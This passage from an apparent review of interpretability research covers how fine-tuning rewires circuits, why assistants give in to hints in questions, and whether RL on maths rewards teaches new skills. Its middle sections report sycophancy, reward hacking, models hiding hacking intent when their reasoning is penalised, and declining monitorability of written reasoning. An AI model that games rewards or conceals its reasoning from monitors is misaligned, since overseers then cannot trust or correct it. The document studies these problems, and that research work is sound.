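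They compared circuits in terms of nodes and edges. A node is an attention head or one layer's block of neurons, and an edge is a connection from one node's output to a later node's input. A model has too many edges to patch one at a time, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each one:

edge score = |(a_corrupted − a_clean) · (average gradient)|

Here a is the activation that the edge carries. The method, called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), takes the gradient with respect to a, rather than the weights, and averages it over five points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

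At each checkpoint during fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They then averaged this ratio over all the checkpoints:

change rate = (nodes or edges that changed since the last checkpoint) / (number in the first circuit)

Edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes, mostly in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared with full fine-tuning and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting components, and contrast this with Prakash and colleagues' result.

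The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads and did not count changed edges, and Wang and colleagues also found that the components stayed similar. The higher rate of change for edges is also partly a result of how changes are counted. A node leaves the circuit only when it loses its last edge, so a node that swaps nine of its ten edges counts as unchanged. An edge that drops out and later returns counts as two changes.

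There is better evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA updates to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On sums and differences with numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the larger updates. On number sequences, the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%. Part of the gain might come from the higher learning rates they used in the selected layers on most tasks.

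The choice of task affects these conclusions in at least two ways. First, the base model can already do some tasks better than others. Llama had a working mechanism for tracking boxes, so researchers could look for the same mechanism after fine-tuning. Pythia got only 18% of the sums and differences up to 300 right, so a circuit that reproduces its behaviour gives mostly wrong answers. That circuit would probably differ from the fine-tuned one whether fine-tuning had built a new algorithm or repaired an old one. Pythia did have some arithmetic ability to repair, since it got 46.9% right with numbers up to 100. Some of its mistakes may also have come from the prompt, which asked for only the final answer, an instruction base models often fail to follow.

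The second is how closely the training data match the test. Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic, so they could get better at tracking boxes only through something the two tasks share. Pythia was trained on the same problems that the researchers tested, so it was much more likely to develop connections for them.

A related problem arises when developers locate the important neurons before fine-tuning and then train only those. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, report that on tasks new to the model, these neurons differ sharply from the ones that matter after fine-tuning. They argue that the search can only find mechanisms that already exist. To address this, they first fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data and use the direction the weights move to estimate which neurons will matter later.

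### Retraining a model to fill in masked text

The effect of the task is easier to isolate when the models stay the same. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two ordinary language models with versions retrained for masked diffusion. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, so it can use text on both sides of a blank. The paper compares Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA.

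Two of the four tasks depended mainly on earlier text. In one, the model had to pick the right name to finish a short story about two people, and in the other it had to give a year later than one in the prompt. The other two tasks depended on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and in infilling it had to supply a missing phrase in the middle of a text.

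Kong and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the 1,000 most important edges in each model, using only problems that both models in a pair had solved. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They also calculated the average depth of the circuit:

depth = Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l

where A_l is the total importance of the components in layer l. In the table, the first overlap is for the Qwen pair and the second is for the Llama pair.

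| Task | Overlap of edges | Depth, Qwen → Dream | Depth, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.193, 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Years | 0.290, 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008, 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225, 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 edges were shared, and an overlap of 0.008 means that about 16 were. On the names task, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%.

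Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining keeps old mechanisms where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the task needs the whole sequence. The changes in layer depth support this better than the overlaps do. On Countdown and infilling, the important components moved about 9–12 layers earlier in both pairs. But for the Qwen pair, infilling had a higher overlap than the names task, the opposite of what the conclusion implies. Retraining also changed the objective, the data and the way the models generate text together, so it is unclear which caused the shift.

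### A setting in which fine-tuning adds a feature

None of these experiments can rule out that an apparently new mechanism was present in the base model in some form that the researchers missed. In a mathematical model, the starting point is known exactly. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, suppose that the right answer for an input x, a list of d numbers, is

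y = Σ max(0, w_i · x), for i = 1 to m + 1

Each direction w_i is a feature. The network learned the first m features perfectly during pretraining, which did not include the last one. The network also has one spare neuron, which starts with tiny random weights.

Fine-tuning has to turn the spare neuron towards the missing feature without disturbing the features already learned. Boursier and Flammarion consider the case where the output weights adjust much faster than the features. A neuron then changes direction at a speed proportional to 1/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the size of its weights, so a neuron of size 0.01 turns about 10,000 times as fast as one of size 1. In the limit where the spare neuron starts infinitely small, it aligns with the new feature while the old features stay fixed.

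This provably works with high probability from a number of examples proportional to d, regardless of how many features the network has already learned. The same number of examples is not enough for a network that starts from random weights. Pretraining thus helps the network learn something that was not part of pretraining.

The proof assumes that all the features are at right angles and that d is large compared with m². Real language models don't meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't show how often they learn new features in practice. It does show that fine-tuning can do more than redirect old mechanisms. Spare capacity seems to have played a similar role in one of Sager and colleagues' small networks, where neurons that addition hardly used helped the network learn subtraction.

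### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

All the circuit comparisons assume that a circuit is a stable description of how a model does a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with up to 4 billion weights. For each example, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of these. They then defined

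reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / (accuracy of the intact model)

The random components come from outside the circuit and match it in number and type. They serve as a control because removing any large part of a model is likely to hurt it. In an invented example, a model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random components and 25% without the circuit, so the circuit's necessity is (70 − 25) / 90 = 0.5. A necessity of zero means that removing the circuit does no more damage than removing random components.

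When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, EAP-IG gave a median reuse of 88.6%. For individual neurons it was only 3.9%, so the important neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. Some of the change that Chen and colleagues found in important neurons could come from this variation rather than from fine-tuning.

Necessity for heads and blocks averaged 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with relevance patching, which calculates the gradients differently. Necessity was close to zero on a task about true and false statements, partly because some of the models had scored barely above chance there to begin with. A separate test used OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 components, and a multiple-choice task about colours. Late in pretraining, removing random components did as much damage as removing a circuit made from the top 10% of components. With the top 30%, removing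 the circuit cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while removing random components cut it to 38–63%.

A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. With EAP-IG, the difference was 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks, so those circuits were not specific to their task, although they were consistent. The difference was 29.4 points for individual neurons, whose circuits were specific but not consistent.

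The choice of method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani compared the heads and blocks in circuits and found an overlap of 0.23 between EAP-IG's and relevance patching's circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Wang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both used EAP-IG, so another method might well have found different changes after fine-tuning. Li and Subramani's figures don't translate directly to those studies, though, because they didn't measure the overlap of edges.

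The entity-tracking circuit may be more specific than these results suggest, because 14 of the 17 components shared by all six task circuits in one of Li and Subramani's models were blocks of neurons, which Prakash and colleagues left out of their circuit. But Prakash and colleagues compared their 72 heads only with random sets of heads, and almost any random set that small would fail. Removing the 72 heads and measuring the damage on unrelated tasks would be a harder test, and it would also be useful for the hint-following heads and reused neurons in later sections. Some damage to arithmetic would fit Prakash and colleagues' account, because training on arithmetic could have improved these heads only if arithmetic uses them too.

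## Why assistant models give in to a hint in the question

Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning can also help explain where an assistant's faults come from, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to the sun, with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. An assistant answers B. If the user adds "I think the answer is A", the assistant may switch to A, even though the user has given no evidence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call this switch caving. They looked for the attention heads responsible for it and tracked them through the stages of post-training.

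A common explanation is that training on human preferences teaches assistants to give in. People who compare two answers sometimes prefer the one that agrees with them. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it in the assistant. If this were the whole explanation, base models would hardly ever give in, because they have had no preference training.

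### Four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks and prepared two versions of each. One was the plain question, and the other included a cue pointing to a wrong option, X. They used four kinds of cue:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X"
- a prior commitment, which is a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model
- a distractor fact, which is an irrelevant fact about X
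- a wrong few-shot example, in which the same question appears earlier in the prompt with X given as its answer

They tested six families of open models, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion weights: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2, Mistral (with its fine-tuned version, Zephyr) and Tulu-3. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 were especially useful because their developers released checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. Tulu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally RL on tasks that a program can check.

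The study uses two main measures:

caving rate = (answers that switch to X) / (questions answered correctly without the cue)

susceptibility = p(X with the cue) − p(X without the cue)

Susceptibility also includes shifts too small to change the answer. If a cue raises the probability of X from 0.05 to 0.30 and the model still picks the right option, its susceptibility is 0.25 but it has not caved. The assistants caved to all four kinds of cue, at rates from 4% to 98%.

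### The same heads for different cues

If each kind of cue worked through its own mechanism, no small set of heads could account for all four. To test this, Gupta and colleagues patched one head at a time, copying its output at the last position from the run on the plain question into the run with the cue. They ranked heads by how often this restored the right answer, then patched the top eight together on switched answers not used in the ranking.

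The eight heads reversed 92% of these switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases were also used to rank the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%.

The overlap between cues also held up in a stricter test. Gupta and colleagues ranked heads using three kinds of cue and tested the top eight on the fourth kind. These heads reversed 60–98% of the switches in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1–6% for random heads.

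But patching these heads could restore the right answer without removing the cue's influence. The patched outputs come from a run in which the model was about to answer correctly. If some of the eight heads write out whichever letter the model has already selected, patching them would restore the right answer whatever had caused the switch. Random heads are a weak control for this, because few of them write out answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with heads that select the letter in any multiple-choice test. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the strongest head reduced caving from 58% to 48%, but also reduced accuracy on questions without a cue from 100% to 83%, so this head does more than respond to cues.

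The results for free-form answers support the same conclusion. When the models answered open questions after a user stated a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed only 15.6% of the switches in a small Gemma model, compared with 1.3–7.1% for random heads. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. The shared circuit may therefore contribute a lot to choosing answer letters and much less to sycophancy in conversation.

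The circuit did have a larger role in one conversational test, in which the model answered correctly, the user challenged the answer, and the model took it back. Patching heads from the circuit reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. The Llama result was below the 50% threshold that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance.

### Base models cave too

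Whether post-training seems to cause caving depends on how researchers format the question. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Base models have little experience with these templates. Four of the six that Gupta and colleagues compared answered only 11–16% of questions without a hint correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. The researchers therefore also tested base models and assistants in plain text, which both can read.

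These are the caving rates, in per cent, on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the cue:

| Model | Plain text, base → assistant | Chat format, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 → 25.1 | 2.0 → 37.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 → 62.4 | 0.0 → 62.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 → 43.0 | 19.4 → 77.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 → 19.3 | 45.9 → 14.5 |
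| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 → 7.8 | 20.5 → 14.8 |

In chat format, post-training seems to make the first four models give in to the hint. In plain text, however, most of the base models already give in often, and post-training clearly reduced this in four of the six. Only OLMo-2 gave in more often after post-training, and that increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the letter probabilities.

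This is strong evidence that models can give in to a hint without preference training. It is weaker evidence that post-training makes assistants more resistant, because people use assistants in chat format and developers didn't train them for plain text.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether post-training had caused caving by changing the heads themselves. They copied weights from the base model into the assistant, six heads at a time. For each head, they copied the query weights, which help determine the tokens it attends to, and the output weights, which determine what it adds to the running sum. If changes to these weights had caused the caving, the copy should have reduced it. But the caving rate rose from 80% to 81–82% in the supervised version of Tulu-3 and fell only from 100% to 95–99% in Gemma-2-2B.

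To check that copying weights can change behaviour a lot, the researchers copied the first 12 layers of Tulu's supervised version into the base model. In chat format, this raised caving from 21% to 90% and accuracy on plain questions from 3% to 72%. In the head-copying test, however, the copied heads still received their inputs from the rest of the assistant, so that test shows only that the difference between base model and assistant does not lie in the heads' weights. As with the entity-tracking circuit, fine-tuning seems to have kept the heads and changed their inputs.

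### Two hundred ordinary examples

Fine-tuning can bring out a model's tendency to give in to hints in chat format, even when the training data has nothing to do with hints. Gupta and colleagues used LoRA to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. On 400 prompts where Meta's own Llama assistant had given in, the tuned models chose the hinted option 86–94% of the time, depending on which 200 examples were used. The supervised version of Tulu-3, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Even training on 200 examples about code brought the rate to 81–91%.

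The eight heads from Meta's assistant also appear to be involved in the models trained on generic examples. Patching them reversed 54–73% of the switched answers in those models, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

The small dataset seemed to produce more giving in than the one with 939,000 examples, possibly because the models tuned on it knew fewer of the answers. They got only 48–54% of the plain questions right, while Tulu's supervised version got 73%, and a model that doesn't know the answer may be easier to sway. The test counted every prompt on which a model chose X, including questions it could not answer anyway. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, susceptibility was about the same for both datasets, at 0.47.

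The simplest reading is that the examples taught the base model to answer questions in chat format, and its existing tendency to follow cues carried over to that format. A prompt alone can partly produce the same effect. When Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, without any training, the base model began giving in to the hint in chat format. It did not when they wrote the same eight exchanges as questions and answers without chat roles. On 41 prompts that the model answered correctly after either version, it gave in on 19 with the dialogue turns and on none without the roles. These prompts came from only 11 questions, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-2-2B, at 7 of 42 prompts against none.

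A steering vector had a similar effect. The researchers computed it from the difference between Tulu's supervised version and the base model at an early layer, using only prompts without cues. When they added it to the base model, the model chose the cued option on 87% of the test prompts, compared with 18% for a random vector. Such a small and general change is enough to make the base model give in to the cue, so a mechanism built specifically to please users is an unlikely explanation of the behavior in these tests.

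### What the final stage of training adds

Post-training may still make assistants more susceptible to hints. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO version of each Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 model with the final version, which had also gone through RL. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons across five model sizes and several sets of cues, and 11 of the increases remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

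The increases were mostly modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. Tulu-3 with 70 billion weights was the only model whose susceptibility did not change. But RL had changed its weights 45 times less than it changed those of the 8-billion-weight version, so the result is weak evidence about how RL affects large models.

To find out how RL had this effect, the researchers ran both versions on the same prompt, then reran one with the other's attention patterns (how much each head takes from each earlier position) in six middle layers, leaving its weights unchanged. They measured M, the fraction of the gap in susceptibility between the two versions that the swap closed. On new questions with suggested answers, M was 0.72–0.73 for Tulu-3 and 0.61–0.62 for OLMo-2, whichever version received the other's patterns. Answers to plain questions stayed correct.

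Such a swap might change behaviour just by disturbing the model, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped other layers as controls. They had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers must change susceptibility more than twice as much as the strongest control. Tulu-3 failed this test because some random sets of layers moved 63–74% of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. All of these sets included layer 17, which contains one of the most important heads in the circuit. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model from layers outside the circuit, and M stayed between −0.3 and 0.3 for every set.

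The second round makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have the same effect. But the researchers noticed the problem with layer 17 on the same questions they used for the second round, so a test on new questions would be more convincing. They are unusually candid in listing thirteen standards that they set in advance and did not meet, and these failures are a reason to treat the finer details as provisional.

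The swap also shows that the change isn't mainly in the heads that attend to the cued option. Adjusting how strongly three of those heads attended to the cue did not move Tulu-3's susceptibility towards the other version's, and it moved OLMo-2's only 36–37% of the way. The six swapped layers lie just below these heads and help determine what information reaches them.

### How far preference training is to blame

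The final RL stage in both models rewards answers that a program has checked, so no rater rewards agreement at that stage. The increase in susceptibility is therefore hard to explain by people's preference for agreement, and Gupta and colleagues don't establish the cause. They found no reliable fall in the models' confidence on plain questions, which counts against the explanation that RL made the models less sure of their answers.

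The evidence about preference training itself is weaker. Zephyr's susceptibility rose by 0.049 after DPO, which could easily be chance. The training recipe as a whole seems to matter more than the last stage. Meta's assistant and Tulu-3 start from the same base model, yet Meta's assistant was less susceptible by 0.15–0.16, a bigger gap than any of the increases during RL.

Preference training doesn't create the tendency to follow hints in a question, though it could strengthen it. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kumarappan and Mujoo in which base models gave in to simulated peer pressure at least as much as assistant models did in 10 of 12 comparisons. They also cite an earlier report by Wei and colleagues that instruction tuning adds sycophancy on questions of opinion. Those questions have no correct answer for the model to abandon, and people may well reward agreement more on them.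 Flattery and praise for bad work are separate behaviors, and multiple-choice tests provide almost no evidence about them.

### Why it is hard to remove

A model's confidence in its answer partly predicts whether it will give in to a hint, but changing that confidence had no consistent effect. In the 13 settings where Gupta and colleagues could steer confidence without harming accuracy, models gave in less often at higher confidence in seven and more often in six.

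Weakening attention to the cue worked much better. In Gemma-2-2B, reducing it to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the caving that a wrong suggestion caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. Users often do know something, so an assistant that ignores them would be worse at its job. The model lacks a way to weigh how good the suggestion is. Gemma-2-2B chose the suggested option 71% of the time even when the user admitted to knowing nothing about the topic and being almost certainly wrong, compared with 14% when there was no suggestion.

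Reasoning in writing before answering helps a model resist a hint when it can work the answer out. This reduced Tulu-3's rate of giving in from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions, probably because the model can't check a recalled fact by calculating.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the hint

When a model reasons and then gives in to a hint, its reasoning may not mention the hint. Gupta and colleagues ran a keyword search on 109 pieces of reasoning that ended with Tulu-3 or OLMo-2 giving in on knowledge questions. The search flagged two, but neither referred to the hint. It could have missed unusual wordings, and nine of the texts had been cut short. Still, someone who read only this reasoning would almost never learn why the answer was wrong.

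In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that cues can affect a model's reasoning as well as its answer, and they called the resulting explanations unfaithful. The models they studied were prompted to reason step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined whether these models are more reliable. According to Gupta and colleagues, reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do, but still in a minority of cases.

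Tests with hints are valuable because researchers know what the explanation should contain. They can run the same question without the hint, and if the answer changes, the hint made the difference. A model can leave the hint out of its explanation without intending to deceive. Its attention heads can use the hint directly while it produces each word of its reasoning, and nothing requires the model to mention it. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful, since the arithmetic result shows that writing out the steps changes the answer.

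A model's written reasoning is more likely to be revealing when the model can't do the task without it. A model can use a hint without writing any working, so a hint may be one of the easiest influences to leave out. A long plan to get around a safeguard might be harder to carry out without writing some of it down. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore recommended that developers monitor written reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that the usefulness of this monitoring might be fragile.

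### Training that makes reasoning less revealing

Written reasoning can lose that usefulness if developers penalise what a model writes in it. Developers worry in particular about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In an OpenAI experiment, *CoT Monitoring*, researchers used a second model to look for reward hacking in the written reasoning and included its assessment in the reward. A little of this training improved behaviour, but with too much, the model still hacked at a significant rate and hid its intent.

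Google later measured a similar effect in a training run that put pressure directly on the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

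If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Much of the fall in hacking-related words would have come from the model writing less about the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who tracked only those words would have concluded that hacking had more than halved.

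This was one small run that did not produce any released model. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure likely caused the decline in mentions.

### Newer models that need to write less

Written reasoning can also become less informative when there is no such pressure, because stronger models can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from those tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

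One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models that AISI tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the change is large. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning therefore won't reliably show the steps of a 40-minute problem, and it is even less likely to show that the model used a hint, which takes no steps.

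AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test shows what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. Newer models aren't always better at it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and nobody noticed when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

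Developers have therefore started to check the activations for influences that may not appear in the text, such as a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic's published results give little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

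## What raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models

Training for Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 ends with RL on answers that a program can check, which is also one of the main ways developers make reasoning models. This kind of RL can raise a model's mathematics score by tens of points. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or the training may have brought out an ability it already had (elicitation). Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is useful for distinguishing these explanations because researchers have raised its scores in some very strange ways.

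In this kind of RL, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used version called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If two of eight answers are right, those two each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

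### Rewards that had nothing to do with the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual reward with worse and worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
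|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. Something already in the model must have produced most of the gain in its mathematics score.

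Shao and colleagues' main candidate explanation is what they call code reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. The researchers also got much of the gain without training by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy by 15 points to 64.4%.

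The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote a lot of code, but it did better when it didn't. Forcing it to use Python cut its accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%. When RL improved this model, 94% of the gain came from problems where it stopped using code. In both models, RL seems to have shifted answers towards whichever method already worked better.

It is still odd that random rewards have any effect, since the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is clipping, a part of GRPO that stops a token's probability from rising much above its old value in one round. With a typical limit of 1.2 times the old value, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. This favours what the model already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

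### Leaked questions and poor starting scores

Random rewards mostly failed to raise scores outside the Qwen family. Scores for Llama and OLMo-2 models stayed flat or fell, and OLMo-2 improved substantially only with correct rewards. One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with faulty rewards, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, also support this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

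Leaked questions make the MATH-500 gains hard to interpret, but memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems. However, it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories, so it may have memorised a method for certain kinds of question as well as some of the answers.

The starting score is another weak point. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the study, a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that RL should at least beat a decent prompt. The same problem arose with GPT-3's film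 reviews, where a clumsy prompt hid an ability the model had.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Checking the Checkers* describes a rival view that clipping is too weak to matter, that the strength of the starting model decides the outcome, and that some models outside the Qwen family gain too. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also argue that random rewards can help without leaked data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 using random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The two versions had sharply different scores, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the rewards nor the random tokens could teach the models anything, so the difference must come from what the instruction brought out in them.

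Correct rewards may not work in the same way as random ones, even though the gains on MATH-500 are similar in size. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. Correct rewards also still worked when Shao and colleagues withheld them from any answer containing Python. Much of the gain from correct rewards may also come from elicitation, but the random-reward experiment can't show how much.

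### Counting problems solved in many attempts

A more direct way to look for new abilities is to give the base model more chances. A model's pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its chance of solving it in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first half the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. (The numbers are invented.)

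| | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.50 + 0.02) / 2 = 26% | (1.00 + 0.92) / 2 = 96% |
| After RL | (0.95 + 0) / 2 = 47.5% | (1.00 + 0) / 2 = 50% |

RL has nearly doubled the ordinary score while cutting the number of problems the model can ever solve.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the RL models wrote.

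With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the models' reasoning on the hardest school word problems they had solved. The base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model had one for 23 of 25. They found a similar pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

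This is good evidence that the RL runs studied mostly increased how often the models produced solutions that their base models could already produce. I am less convinced by the paper's stronger claim, that a model's reasoning after RL remains bounded by its base model.

Nobody can tell from 128 attempts whether a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries or can never solve it. An improvement from one success in 1,000 tries to nine in ten matters to anyone who needs a single answer and can't check 1,000.

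Other training methods do raise pass@k. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, let models solve problems that their base models could not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a form of RL can do the same. The model first gets guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, and then trains with RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the teacher's guidance comes from outside the model, so the result resembles distillation more than it refutes Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues suggested that RL on a larger scale, or over many turns of interaction with an environment, might add new abilities without such help.

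### Steering a base model to reason

If RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, someone who supplied the timing should be able to make the base model reason well without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models:

1. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It sorted the sentences into 5–15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
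2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token.
3. They let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two preferred different next tokens, the autoencoder picked a category from the reasoning model's activations, and they added that category's vector to the base model's.

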